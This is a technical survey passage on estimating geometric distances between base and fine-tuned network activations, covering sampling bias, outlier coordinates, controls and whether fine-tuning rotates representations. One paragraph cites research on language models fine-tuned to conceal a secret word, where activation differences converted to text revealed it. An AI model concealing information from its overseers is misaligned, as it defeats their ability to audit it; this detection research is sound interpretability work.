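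The effect is smaller in language models. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models by matching each coordinate in one model to its most correlated coordinate in another, then measuring the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better in every pair of models, including two that differed only in their random seed. They also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than randomly rotated ones did, but much less well than the best rotation the researchers found.

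If fine-tuning rotated a model's residual stream and adjusted the weights to compensate exactly, the model's predictions and every rotation-invariant measure would stay the same, but any coordinates with extreme values and any units with a recognisable meaning could disappear.

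## How should the distances be estimated from real activations?

To estimate the four distances, a researcher runs the same texts through both models, subtracts each model's mean activation to get the matrices X and Y, and computes the feature covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ and the cross-covariance C = XᵀY/n. The main source of error is too few independent inputs, which tends to make the Bures-Wasserstein distance B too large and the Procrustes distance P too small.

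### Preparing the activations

Both models must process exactly the same tokens (words and word fragments). Chat models often wrap a prompt in formatting tokens, so the base model must receive those too. If each model generated its own answer, the rows of X and Y would no longer correspond, and neither the raw displacement D nor P would be meaningful. Krishnagopal also uses the same held-out examples at every checkpoint of a training run, because a change of sample could look like a change in the representation.

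Centring removes the squared mean shift, ‖m₁ − m₂‖², from D². Researchers should report that shift separately, because it can contain much of what fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that had learned to conceal a secret word. In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the activations before the user's prompt are the same for every prompt. Their covariance across prompts is therefore zero, and fine-tuning can change only their mean. The researchers used a network trained to describe activations to convert the changes into text, and the descriptions named the secret word most often at one of these positions. Centring at each position would have removed all of that information.

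Many studies also divide each covariance by its trace, so that the total variance is 1. This makes layers of different scale comparable, but it hides uniform growth or shrinkage and can attribute a change to the wrong direction. Suppose a cloud has variances of 4 and 1, and fine-tuning raises only the first, to 9. After normalisation, the variances go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1. The second axis did not change, but it now appears to have lost half its variance and accounts for 85% of the normalised B². Dividing both covariances by the base model's total variance avoids this problem and still gives a number without units.

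### Computing the four distances

Each squared distance equals tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ minus twice one other term. Here ‖·‖₊ is again the sum of the singular values, and λᵢ and μᵢ are the sorted eigenvalues of Σ₁ and Σ₂.

| Distance | Term to double and subtract |
|---|---|
| Raw displacement, D | tr C |
| Bures-Wasserstein distance, B | ‖Σ₁^½ Σ₂^½‖₊ |
| Procrustes distance, P | ‖C‖₊ |
| Spectral distance, E | Σ √(λᵢμᵢ) |

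The program can accumulate the three matrices and the means as it reads the texts, without storing any activations. With 4,096 coordinates, each matrix takes about 134 megabytes. A Gram matrix for 100,000 inputs would take 80 gigabytes, so the formula for P that uses C needs far less memory than the equivalent one that uses Gram matrices.

Only B requires matrix square roots. Computing one takes roughly a modest constant times d³ operations, where d³ is about 70 billion at this width. Building a covariance from 100,000 inputs takes roughly nd², or 1.7 trillion, so the square root may not be the slowest step. If there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the singular values of the n-by-n matrix YXᵀ give the same term without a matrix square root.

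These calculations need double precision, because B² is often a small difference between large numbers. Some language models have activations of around 8,000, whose square is 64 million. Single-precision numbers of that size are 4 apart, so adding a coordinate's variance of 1 to a total that large would not change it. Square roots also magnify small errors near zero, where an error of 10⁻⁸ in an eigenvalue can become an error of 10⁻⁴ in its square root.

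Rounding can also turn an eigenvalue that should be zero into a tiny negative number, which has no real square root. Krishnagopal's code first makes each matrix exactly symmetric and then sets negative eigenvalues to zero. Recording the largest magnitude set to zero is useful because anything well above rounding error points to a bug.

### How large is the sampling error?

Even if a model doesn't change at all, the covariance of a sample differs from the true covariance, and the distance between them is positive. The small-change formula shows by how much. Suppose the true covariance is the identity and the activations are n independent Gaussian draws. Each off-diagonal entry of the sample covariance then has an error with variance 1/n, and each diagonal entry an error with variance 2/n. All the eigenvalues are 1, so the formula reduces to a quarter of the sum of squared errors:

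expected B² ≈ ¼ [d(d − 1)/n + 2d/n] = d(d + 1)/(4n) ≈ d²/(4n).

With 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 draws, this is about 42, or 1% of the total variance of 4,096. In terms of B itself the error looks larger: 6.5, compared with a root-mean-square activation length of 64. The identity is the worst case for a given total variance. For other covariances, the same calculation gives

expected B² ≈ (1/2n) [Σ λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) + ½ tr Σ],

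where the first sum runs over all pairs i and j. The result is much smaller if most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that the bias of the ordinary estimate is of order d²/n in the worst case. They assumed independent Gaussian draws from one distribution and exact knowledge of the other. The variance is only of order d/n + d²/n². In the example above, this means a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 or less, compared with a bias of 42. Repeating the measurement on fresh samples would therefore give almost the same wrong answer each time, and the agreement could be mistaken for accuracy.

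If the two covariances come from separate samples, their errors add up. *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions* (Tiomoko and Couillet, 2019) simulates this with 512 coordinates and samples of 1,024 and 2,048. The true squared distance was 0.0241 per coordinate, but the ordinary estimate averaged 0.1953, about eight times as large. The small-change formula gives an upper limit of about 0.19 per coordinate for the excess, close to the 0.17 in the simulation. The paper's correction, which estimates the true eigenvalues from the sample ones, gave a squared distance of 0.0245 per coordinate.

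### Why the same inputs help, and why tokens are not independent

Running the same inputs through both models cancels much of this error. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the two sample covariances would be identical and B would be exactly zero. More generally, if fine-tuning moves each activation h to hT, where T only stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, then T is the optimal map between the sample covariances as well as the true ones. The estimated B² is therefore the mean squared distance the sampled activations move, which has no upward bias.

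A large rotation removes this advantage. Suppose the true covariance is the identity and fine-tuning applies a random rotation. The true B is zero, because rotation leaves an identity covariance unchanged. But the rotation also turns the sampling errors, so they no longer cancel, and the estimated B² with 100,000 inputs is about 84. A researcher could mistake this sampling error for a change in the shape of the activation cloud.

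In these formulas, n counts independent draws, but tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a topic and a style and each activation depends on the tokens before it. If each text supplies m tokens, and the products that make up a covariance entry have a correlation r within a text, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tokens. With 100 texts of 1,000 tokens and r as low as 0.01, that factor is about 11, so the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to only about 9,100 independent ones, and the expected error rises from 42 to about 460. Taking ten tokens from each of 10,000 texts instead would keep the error at about 46. In the extreme case, the same fixed text comes before every user's prompt, and a thousand prompts provide only one independent draw of the activations on that text.

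### Correcting the bias

Extrapolation is the simplest correction. Chen and colleagues show that the bias with n inputs is a/n plus smaller terms, where a is unknown but fixed. A researcher can cancel the a/n terms by splitting N inputs into groups of N/3 and 2N/3, doubling the larger group's estimate of B², and subtracting the smaller group's estimate. Chen and colleagues extended this to the next terms. When they compared Inception network activations for generated images, their second-order version was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the first-order version with 50,000. They also developed a method that estimates the terms of the error directly from separate batches, and proved that it needs the fewest possible samples, up to a constant factor.

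Extrapolation works badly when the sample is much smaller than the number of coordinates. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tried it with 150 images and 2,048 coordinates, and extrapolation closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample value.

The correction by Tiomoko and Couillet assumes two independent samples. When a base and a fine-tuned model process the same texts, their sampling errors already largely cancel, so the correction would subtract too much. Extrapolation is easier to adapt because both models can use the same subset of texts at each sample size.

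### Fitting the rotation on one half of the texts

The Procrustes distance has the opposite bias, because the rotation's many free parameters can fit chance patterns in the sample. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, random activations with equal variance in every direction have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular. So if there are far fewer inputs than dimensions, some rotation will match two unrelated sets of such activations almost perfectly, and P will be close to zero.

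Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, measured how slowly this bias disappears. In a difficult case they constructed, the error in P² per coordinate shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many inputs.

The remedy is to fit the rotation on half of the texts and score it on the other half:

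1. Split the data by text, so that tokens from one text never appear in both halves.
2. Subtract the means of the fitting half from both halves.
3. Write the fitting half's cross-covariance as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and set Q = VUᵀ.
4. On the other half, compute tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr(CQ), which is the mean squared distance that remains after the rotation.
5. Exchange the halves, repeat, and average the two scores.

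On average, the fitting half underestimates P² because the rotation was fitted to those inputs, and the scoring half overestimates it because the rotation is not quite the best one for the whole population. The true P² therefore lies between the two expected values, and a wide gap means that the researcher needs more texts. P never exceeds D on the fitting half, but it can on the scoring half, in which case the rotation has made the alignment worse.

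When there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the data do not determine the rotation in every direction. One can restrict the comparison to the directions with the most variance, but this misses changes in the others.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for either the squared Procrustes distance or CKA, so a correction can only reduce the bias. They recommend considering the straight-line distance between centred Gram matrices, which is also unaffected by rotating either representation separately and has an unbiased estimator. The bias in the usual calculation comes partly from comparing each input with itself, and their estimator leaves those comparisons out. They suggest resampling the data to measure the estimate's uncertainty, except when the distance is near zero, where resampling is unreliable and a permutation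 test is one alternative.

Pospisil and colleagues developed an estimator for Procrustes similarity that lets the user limit bias in exchange for more variance. They tested it on recordings from mouse visual cortex, in cases where the true similarity was known to be 0 (different neurons responding to different images) or 1 (the same neurons responding to the same images twice). The new estimator was much better at 0, but the ordinary one was better at 1. A lightly fine-tuned model is probably close to its base, so the ordinary estimate with a held-out rotation is more suitable.

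Another option is to compare a similarity score with its value when no real relationship exists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a correction for any bounded score, including the highest score among many pairs of layers. But a fine-tuned model is already related to its base, so scoring higher than unrelated activations is a very weak test.

### Outlier coordinates and the first token

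A few coordinates can determine the entire estimated distance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while in other models it takes hundreds of components to explain that much.

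*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these outliers occur in a small set of fixed coordinates and at particular tokens, mainly the first token of a text and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The outliers appear in the early layers, persist through the middle layers, and fade in the final ones.

Suppose one token in a thousand is the first in its sequence and has an activation of 8,000 in one coordinate, which is zero for all other tokens. That coordinate has a variance of about 64,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1, the large coordinate accounts for 94% of the total variance. If fine-tuning raised the 8,000 by 1%, B² would grow by 6.4, the same as if the standard deviation of every other coordinate changed by 4%. Rotating the large coordinate's axis by one degree towards another axis would add about 19 to B².

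The first token can also distort similarity scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that when activations were averaged over all tokens, almost any two words, even randomly chosen ones, had a cosine similarity close to 1. The paper had to exclude the first token.

Excluding the first token doesn't remove every outlier. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that some coordinates in the last layer are extreme for most inputs and help models predict frequent words. Since these coordinates affect behaviour, a researcher should report the distances both with and without them, removing the same coordinates from both models.

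Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation would also reduce the influence of outliers, but it would spoil the test for rotation. The standard deviations depend on the choice of axes, so a pure rotation would generally no longer give a Procrustes distance of zero.

### Which texts should the models read?

The measured change depends heavily on the inputs. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared neutral prompts with prompts from the fine-tuning domain. They used 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four models, each version with its own secret word, and ten prompts of each type. Their measure rescales all activations to the same length, takes the mean squared difference between the original and fine-tuned models, and divides it by the typical spread among neutral prompts in the original model. A value of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as the spread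 among neutral prompts.

| Model | Median shift, in-domain prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 |

In-domain prompts shifted the activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral ones. This raw displacement includes any rotation and any shift in the mean, but it still shows that a small distance on general text can't rule out a much larger change in the fine-tuning domain. Researchers should measure the two kinds of text separately, because a small share of in-domain texts would barely affect a pooled average. Estimating a covariance also takes far more than ten prompts.

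Using both neutral and in-domain text also makes the test for rotation stricter. If fine-tuning only rotated the representation, a rotation fitted on neutral activations should also align the in-domain activations, provided the neutral activations vary in the same directions. If the rotation aligns only the neutral activations, the in-domain change includes something other than that rotation.

### Controls

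The easiest control is to multiply Y by a known rotation and repeat the analysis. P and E should stay the same, and the new fitted rotation should undo the added one. The added rotation should move the activations about as far as fine-tuning did, since a much larger one would be easier to detect.

A more complete version rotates the residual stream of a copy of the base model and adjusts its weights to compensate, as described in the previous section. The copy should give the same outputs, and any P that remains reflects rounding and sampling error. When Krishnagopal applied a common rotation to small networks, the outputs changed by less than 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the distances stayed the same. A compensated rescaling of individual units also preserved the outputs, but lowered the distance between the first and last checkpoints by 7%.

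Comparing the base model's activation covariances on two halves of the inputs shows how large B can become from sampling alone. In the identity example, with 50,000 inputs in each half, B² would be about 168. The comparison between models should have a smaller error, because it uses all the inputs and they are the same for both models.

A second fine-tuning run, with the same data but a different random seed, shows how much of the movement depends on the seed. If the two runs moved the activations in unrelated directions, the squared displacement between the two fine-tuned models would be the sum of their squared displacements from the base model. It would be close to zero if both runs made the same change. Researchers can also check whether the two fitted rotations agree.

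Finally, any further training moves activations, so a control model should continue training on the original data with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps as in fine-tuning. Krishnagopal measures this drift in small networks by training them for 30 more epochs after the main run of 180. For many language models the original data is not public, so the control model has to train on similar general text instead. If its activations move as far as the fine-tuned model's, the size of the movement can't be attributed to the new data.

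## What have studies that used the distance on network activations found?

The most detailed evidence on the Bures-Wasserstein distance, B, comes from small networks trained from scratch, where B tracks how a representation forms. Other studies have used B or closely related measures to compare categories within one network or to limit how much activations change during training. No study appears to have measured B between a language model's feature covariances before and after fine-tuning and separated out the part due to rotation.

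### Comparing categories inside one network

An early application compared different inputs rather than different models. Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, showed pictures of 64 objects, grouped into eight categories, to ten image networks of the same design. Three of the networks had learned from labelled images and seven from unlabelled ones. For each pair of categories, the researchers divided the two activation covariances by their traces and then computed the distance:

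B² = 2 − 2‖Σ₁^½Σ₂^½‖₊ / √(tr Σ₁ tr Σ₂).

Dividing each covariance by its trace removes the effect of the overall size of the cloud of activations. At the last layer before the output, the categories were closer together by this measure in networks trained without labels than in those trained with labels. When the researchers shuffled the pictures between categories, the two kinds of network no longer differed.

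Both categories pass through the same network, so they share its coordinates. The researcher therefore wants to detect differences in orientation, and B's sensitivity to rotation is an advantage.

To test whether the distance mattered in practice, Kuoch and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicted one property, such as size or position, from the activations for one object, and then applied it to another object. The regression transferred less well between objects whose covariances were further apart. They had also predicted that the distance would rise with a second measure of mismatch, based on fitting one regression to both objects, but it did not.

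### How directly a representation forms

Krishnagopal applied the same normalised distance to a single network at successive training checkpoints. The path length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring checkpoints, and the endpoint distance is the distance between the first and last. Tortuosity is the path length divided by the endpoint distance, so it is 1 for a direct path and higher for a roundabout one.

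In the main experiments, each input was ten random numbers, and the network had to combine the signs of the first one, two, three or four to get the correct answer. In the first version, it had to identify the exact pattern of signs, so the number of classes grew from 2 to 16. In the parity version, it only had to decide whether the number of positive signs was odd or even, so there were always two classes.

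Krishnagopal then repeated the parity task with images. One version used dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes with known positions and sizes. Another used three CIFAR-10 photographs joined side by side, and the correct answer depended on the combination of animals and vehicles. The table gives the mean tortuosity in each experiment.

| Factors to combine | Sign pattern, 180 epochs | Parity, stopped at 75% accuracy | Parity, 300 updates | dSprites, 35 epochs | CIFAR-10, near 70% accuracy |
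|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 3.01 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 2.88 | 4.93 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 3.15 | 7.13 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 4.18 | 5.14 | – | – |

Tortuosity rose with the number of factors in every experiment. In the parity experiments, networks stopped at the same accuracy had trained for different lengths of time, about 2 updates for the one-factor task and about 175 for the four-factor task. The trend remained when they were all trained for 300 updates. The CIFAR-10 comparison matches accuracy but probably not training time. In one of its five one-factor runs, the path length equals the endpoint distance, as it would if the network got close to 70% accuracy after a single epoch.

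Most of the rise in tortuosity comes from the path length. In the 300-update runs, path length rose from 1.60 to 4.59 between one and four factors, while the endpoint distance fell from 1.26 to 0.89. The normalised distance can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, which it reaches when two clouds vary in entirely separate directions. Path length has no such limit, so a long path always gives a high tortuosity. The three-factor dSprites networks had a mean path length of 8.5, so their mean tortuosity had to be at least 6. For long runs, tortuosity therefore mainly measures total movement.

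The measured path also depends on how often checkpoints are saved. When Krishnagopal kept only every twentieth checkpoint, tortuosity on the four-factor sign task fell from 2.05 to 1.71, but the order of the tasks stayed the same.

The small-change version of the distance gives a more local result. If small changes dφ in the input factors move the normalised covariance slightly, then

B² ≈ ¼ dφᵀF dφ,

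where F is a matrix called the quantum Fisher information. Its largest entries belong to the factors that move the representation most. In a task with eight input factors, only two of which mattered, those two accounted for 22% of the total sensitivity before training and 93% afterwards. Measuring how much the raw activations changed, without using covariances, gave 84% after training. The distance therefore responded to what the network had learned, although its calculation used no labels.

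### Does the path predict later drift?

To test whether the path contains information about the finished network, Krishnagopal trained 30 new networks on each of the four sign-pattern tasks, then trained them for another 30 epochs. Drift was the distance between the representations before and after those extra epochs. Among networks trained on the same task, an increase of one standard deviation in tortuosity predicted 0.87 standard deviations more drift (p = 0.0009). Endpoint distance did not predict drift (p = 0.885).

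Tortuosity also predicted how far the representation moved when Krishnagopal randomly perturbed the trained weights by 2% of their total size (coefficient 0.51, p = 0.0002). Endpoint distance again had no detectable relationship with that movement (p = 0.325).

The first result may partly reflect persistence. A network whose representation is still moving at epoch 180 has accumulated a longer path, and its representation is likely to keep moving over the next 30 epochs. The regression compares tortuosity only with endpoint distance, which would not capture this. The distance covered during the last 30 epochs of the original run would be a stronger baseline. Persistence explains the weight-perturbation result less directly, because that test involves no further training, but a representation that is unusually sensitive to the network's weights would probably also move further at every update.

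The extra epochs used the same task, so they are not fine-tuning in the usual sense. Researchers could look for a similar relationship in language models with public intermediate checkpoints, but this result doesn't show that one exists there.

### Rotations between checkpoints

In Krishnagopal's invariance check, described earlier, applying the same rotation at every checkpoint left the distances unchanged. A compensated rescaling of individual units shortened the endpoint distance slightly and the path by 5%, so tortuosity changed by only 2.4% on average.

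This confirms that the choice of starting coordinates doesn't matter, as long as every checkpoint uses the same ones. It doesn't test a rotation that arises during training, which would generally change B.

Suppose a cloud has normalised variances of 0.8 and 0.2, and training turns it steadily through 90° while the output weights compensate. Each small turn of θ radians adds about 0.6θ to the path, so the path length is about 0.94. The endpoint distance is √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The tortuosity, the ratio of path length to endpoint distance, is therefore 1.49, although the arrangement of the inputs never changed and the network gave the same outputs throughout. If the cloud turned through 180°, the endpoint distance would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

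Rotation alone could thus produce values as large as some of those in the first experiment. But it is unlikely to explain the main trend, which persisted when Krishnagopal replaced B with √(1 − CKA), a measure that ignores any rotation between checkpoints. The average tortuosity still rose with every added factor, and the full ordering held in nine of ten runs, compared with ten of ten for B. With the Frobenius distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of two covariances), the ordering held in eight of ten.

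The agreement also means the finding doesn't depend on the Bures-Wasserstein formula. Krishnagopal preferred B because of its link to quantum Fisher information, not because the other distances failed.

The CKA check covered only the relationship between tortuosity and task complexity. The regression on later drift used B to measure both the path and the outcome, so rotation could have contributed to both. Since the same examples passed through every checkpoint, one could repeat the analysis with the Procrustes distance, which removes the best-fitting rotation at each step.

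### What does a small distance guarantee?

Krishnagopal also proved a limit on how much two representations can differ if B between their normalised covariances is small. Take a symmetric matrix M whose eigenvalues all lie between −m and m, and average hMhᵀ over the centred activations h. After division by the total variance, this average is tr(MΣ). For two normalised covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂,

|tr(MΣ₁) − tr(MΣ₂)| ≤ 2mB√(1 − B²/4).

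The proof first bounds the left side by m times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of Σ₁ − Σ₂. The Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality from quantum information theory then limits that sum to 2√(1 − F²), where F is now the trace term in the distance formula, tr(Σ₁^½Σ₂Σ₁^½)^½. Because B² = 2 − 2F, substituting F = 1 − B²/2 gives the bound.

The share of variance along a single direction is one such average, for which M has eigenvalues 0 and 1. Both covariances have trace 1, so subtracting half the identity from M leaves the difference between the two shares unchanged and reduces m to ½. The shares can therefore differ by at most B√(1 − B²/4). If B is 0.1, no direction's share of the total variance can change by more than about ten percentage points.

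That is reassuring about the directions with the most variance but is weak evidence about the others. If fine-tuning erased a direction with 1% of the variance and left the rest in proportion, B would be only about 0.10, but a probe that relied on that direction would stop working. Krishnagopal notes that the bound doesn't control labels, downstream accuracy or any property of the activations beyond their covariance.

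### The distance as a training penalty

Krishnagopal also used the distance to discourage movement, by building an optimizer that takes smaller steps in the weight directions that move the representation most. In small networks trained to 72% accuracy, the average tortuosity was 1.90 with this optimizer, 2.66 with Adam and 2.08 with plain gradient descent. The optimizer needed 66 updates on average, compared with 47 for Adam. A standard method that instead measures changes in the network's outputs had an average tortuosity of 1.99, and the two methods could not be distinguished in the 30 runs.

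*AEGIS* uses the idea in fine-tuning. Its base model is PaliGemma2-3B, which answers questions about images, and the fine-tuning teaches it to control a robot arm. Before training, the method runs 3,000 image questions through the model and records the mean and variance of each coordinate at each of 26 layers. During training, it computes the same statistics on each batch of robot data and measures, for each layer,

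(1/d) Σ (change in mean)² + (1/d) Σ (change in standard deviation)²,

where both sums run over the d coordinates. The method doesn't add this penalty to the training objective. It computes the gradient that would reduce the penalty, and if the robot task pulls a layer's weights the opposite way, it removes that part of the update. On average this removed 0.62% of the update's squared size. Accuracy on a separate set of image questions was 60.2% after training, almost exactly the base model's 60.15%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.4%.

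*AEGIS* ignores the covariances between coordinates to save compute and reduce noise. The sampling formula from the previous section supports the second reason. A batch contains about 4,096 tokens, and each layer has 2,048 coordinates. If the tokens were independent and every coordinate had variance 1, sampling error alone would make the full squared distance about 256, out of a total variance of 2,048. Using only the variances would reduce that error to about 0.25.

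The drawback is that a common rotation can change the result, as an earlier section showed. If two base models differed only by a compensated rotation of the residual stream, *AEGIS* could remove different parts of their updates and so produce different fine-tuned models.

The penalty is also a poor measurement of drift, because it compares different inputs as well as different models. The reference statistics come from questions about images, and the later ones come from robot data. The penalty stayed between 712 and 758 throughout the run. If it had mainly reflected changes in the model, it should have started near zero, so most of it probably came from the existing difference between the two kinds of input. *AEGIS* also doesn't test another penalty in the same procedure, so we can't tell whether its success depends on the Wasserstein formula.

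*Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict the effects of actions, and it penalises the Bures-Wasserstein distance between the covariance of the model's internal codes and a round target with variance 1 in every available direction. Because the target has no orientation, the squared distance reduces to Σ(σᵢ − 1)², where the σᵢ are the standard deviations of the codes along their principal axes. The penalty therefore uses the full covariance but doesn't change when the codes are rotated within the available directions.

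*Hamiltonian JEPA* also gives a reason to prefer the Bures-Wasserstein distance to the squared Frobenius distance. As a direction collapses and its σ approaches zero, the slope of (σ − 1)² approaches −2, so training keeps pushing the direction to expand. The slope of (σ² − 1)², the corresponding term in the squared Frobenius distance, approaches zero, so the push disappears.

### A penalty that allows rotation

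Fine-tuning needs a different target, namely the pretrained representation, which does have an orientation. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, designed a method called RepSim that lets the fine-tuned representation rotate freely. They started from the Procrustes problem of making Y close to a rotated and rescaled copy of X. To save computation, they replaced the activations with covariances and added this penalty to the training objective:

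‖Σ₂ − QᵀΣ₁Q‖².

The rotation Q is learned along with the network. The penalty is a squared Frobenius distance, not a Bures-Wasserstein distance, so it has the weakness that *Hamiltonian JEPA* describes and does little to restore a direction that fine-tuning has flattened.

Replacing the activations with covariances also discards the pairing of inputs. If training found the best Q at every step, the penalty would equal Σ(λᵢ − μᵢ)², the square of the Gromov-Bures-Wasserstein distance from an earlier section, and would constrain only the list of variances.

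In practice, RepSim preserved more than the variances. Zu and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on five medical datasets and compared the result with the pretrained model using CKA, which does depend on the pairing. The average CKA was 0.52 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.68 with RepSim, though RepSim's average classification score was about one percentage point lower. On chest X-rays, however, CKA was slightly lower with RepSim, at 0.55 compared with 0.58. One possible reason for the higher average CKA is that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained arrangement, and Q, which is learned gradually, can't compensate for every change at once.

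The experiment gives only weak evidence that the freedom to rotate matters. Learning Q instead of keeping it fixed raised CKA from 0.56 to 0.60 on a dataset of skin lesions, where repeated runs varied by about 0.02. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Batch size had a much larger effect, as CKA was 0.21 with batches of 4 images and 0.60 with batches of 128. Even 128 images are too few to determine a covariance in 768 dimensions, so sampling error probably affected all of these results.

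### Related measurements on fine-tuned language models

Lin and Sun compared the activations entering the output head in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with those in fine-tuned versions of the models. After they fine-tuned Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the cosine between the old and new activation matrices was 0.94 on one general-knowledge benchmark and 0.76 on another. With activations of nearly equal overall size, a cosine of 0.76 means that the mean squared raw displacement was about 48% of the mean squared activation length.

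These main fine-tuning results don't include a fitted rotation, so they don't show how much of the displacement a rotation could explain. The paper's main comparison with the best rotation is for quantised models, whose weights are stored at lower precision. Lin and Sun also kept the output head frozen during fine-tuning, so if the head has full rank, it could not exactly cancel a rotation at this layer.

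*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models from 11 families with their instruction-tuned versions. CKA fell by 12.9% on average. A pure rotation would have left it at 1, so the arrangement of the inputs must have changed to some extent. A second measure, based on the ranking of cosine distances between inputs, fell by 25.1%. Raju describes the method behind this measure as sensitive to rotation because it splits the coordinates into two halves. But the formula used for these pairs correlates one table of distances from each model, and a rotation doesn't change those tables if they use all the coordinates. The study also computed a Procrustes measure, but without the raw displacement or the Bures-Wasserstein distance, it can't be used to tell whether the activations also rotated.

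*PEFT-Arena*, described earlier, comes closer because it reports raw and Procrustes residuals for fine-tuned language models, which are enough to estimate what share of the movement a rotation explains.

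## Does fine-tuning rotate representations in practice?

Fine-tuning probably rotates representations very little. Gradient descent does not tend to rotate a network's activations in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged, and autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its fine-tuned versions. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have rarely fitted a rotation between base and fine-tuned activations and reported how much of the change it explains.

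### Why gradient descent does not favour rotation

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. A compensated rotation changes the weights but not the outputs, so the loss stays the same. The loss therefore has zero slope in the direction of such a rotation, and a gradient descent step has no component along it.

We can make this exact for a transformer whose RMSNorm has no separate gains. We stack all the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the transposes of all the matrices that read from it, into one matrix Z with d columns. A compensated rotation replaces Z with ZQ and leaves the loss unchanged. For a very small rotation, Q is approximately I + S, where S is antisymmetric (Sᵀ = −S), and the first-order change in the loss is tr(GᵀZS), where G is the gradient with respect to Z. This change must be zero for every antisymmetric S, so GᵀZ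 must be symmetric.

A step of size η gives the new weights Z′ = Z − ηG, so the matrix

ZᵀZ′ = ZᵀZ − ηZᵀG

is symmetric too. The rotation that brings Z′ closest to Z is the one that maximises tr(ZᵀZ′Q). If the columns of Z are linearly independent and the step is small, ZᵀZ′ has only positive eigenvalues, and the best choice is Q = I. A rotation therefore explains none of the weights' movement in a single step.

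The linear network from the first section, with hidden activations h = xV and outputs y = hW, obeys a stricter rule. W can compensate for any invertible map applied to h, not just a rotation, and the same argument then gives G_VᵀV = WG_Wᵀ for the gradients of the two matrices. The matrix M = VᵀV − WWᵀ therefore stays constant during training when the steps are very small. A compensated rotation Q would turn M into QᵀMQ, so fine-tuning can end in a pure compensated rotation only if QᵀMQ = M. If the eigenvalues of M all differ, only flips along its eigenvectors satisfy this.

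### How a rotation could still arise

The rule for the residual stream covers single steps, but several steps without a rotation can combine into a map that includes one. For example, stretching the plane by a factor of 2 along the first axis, and then by a factor of 2 along the diagonal (1, 1), gives a stretch plus a turn of 6.3°, although neither step is a rotation. The effect is much weaker for small changes. If both stretches are only 10%, the turn is 0.13°.

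Training is also noisy, because each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of texts. This noise makes the path of the weights more irregular, which can add to the rotation that builds up over many steps. It doesn't push directly towards a compensated rotation, because such a rotation leaves the outputs unchanged on every text. Rounding errors and dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, can rotate the weights directly.

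Adam can produce a rotation in a single step because it scales the update to each weight separately. Suppose a weight vector is (2, 1) and the loss depends only on its length, falling as the vector gets shorter. Gradient descent would move the vector straight towards the origin. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, so a step of 0.1 gives (1.9, 0.9), which is rotated 1.2° from the original direction.

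A large rotation would also require large changes to the weights. Rotating every direction by 10° changes Z by 17% of its size. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ move it by at most about 0.01, or by about 0.00032 if the steps have random signs. For weights with a typical size of 0.02, a change of 0.00032 is 1.6%, which would produce a rotation of about 1° even if all of it went into rotation.

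*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same symmetry. Its appendix argues that an optimiser drifts along rotations because they preserve the loss and add almost nothing to penalties such as weight decay, while changing the singular values of the weights raises the training objective more. But neither the loss nor ordinary weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights, pushes the optimiser along a compensated rotation, because both have zero slope in that direction. Such a rotation also can't improve performance on the new task, since it leaves every output unchanged.

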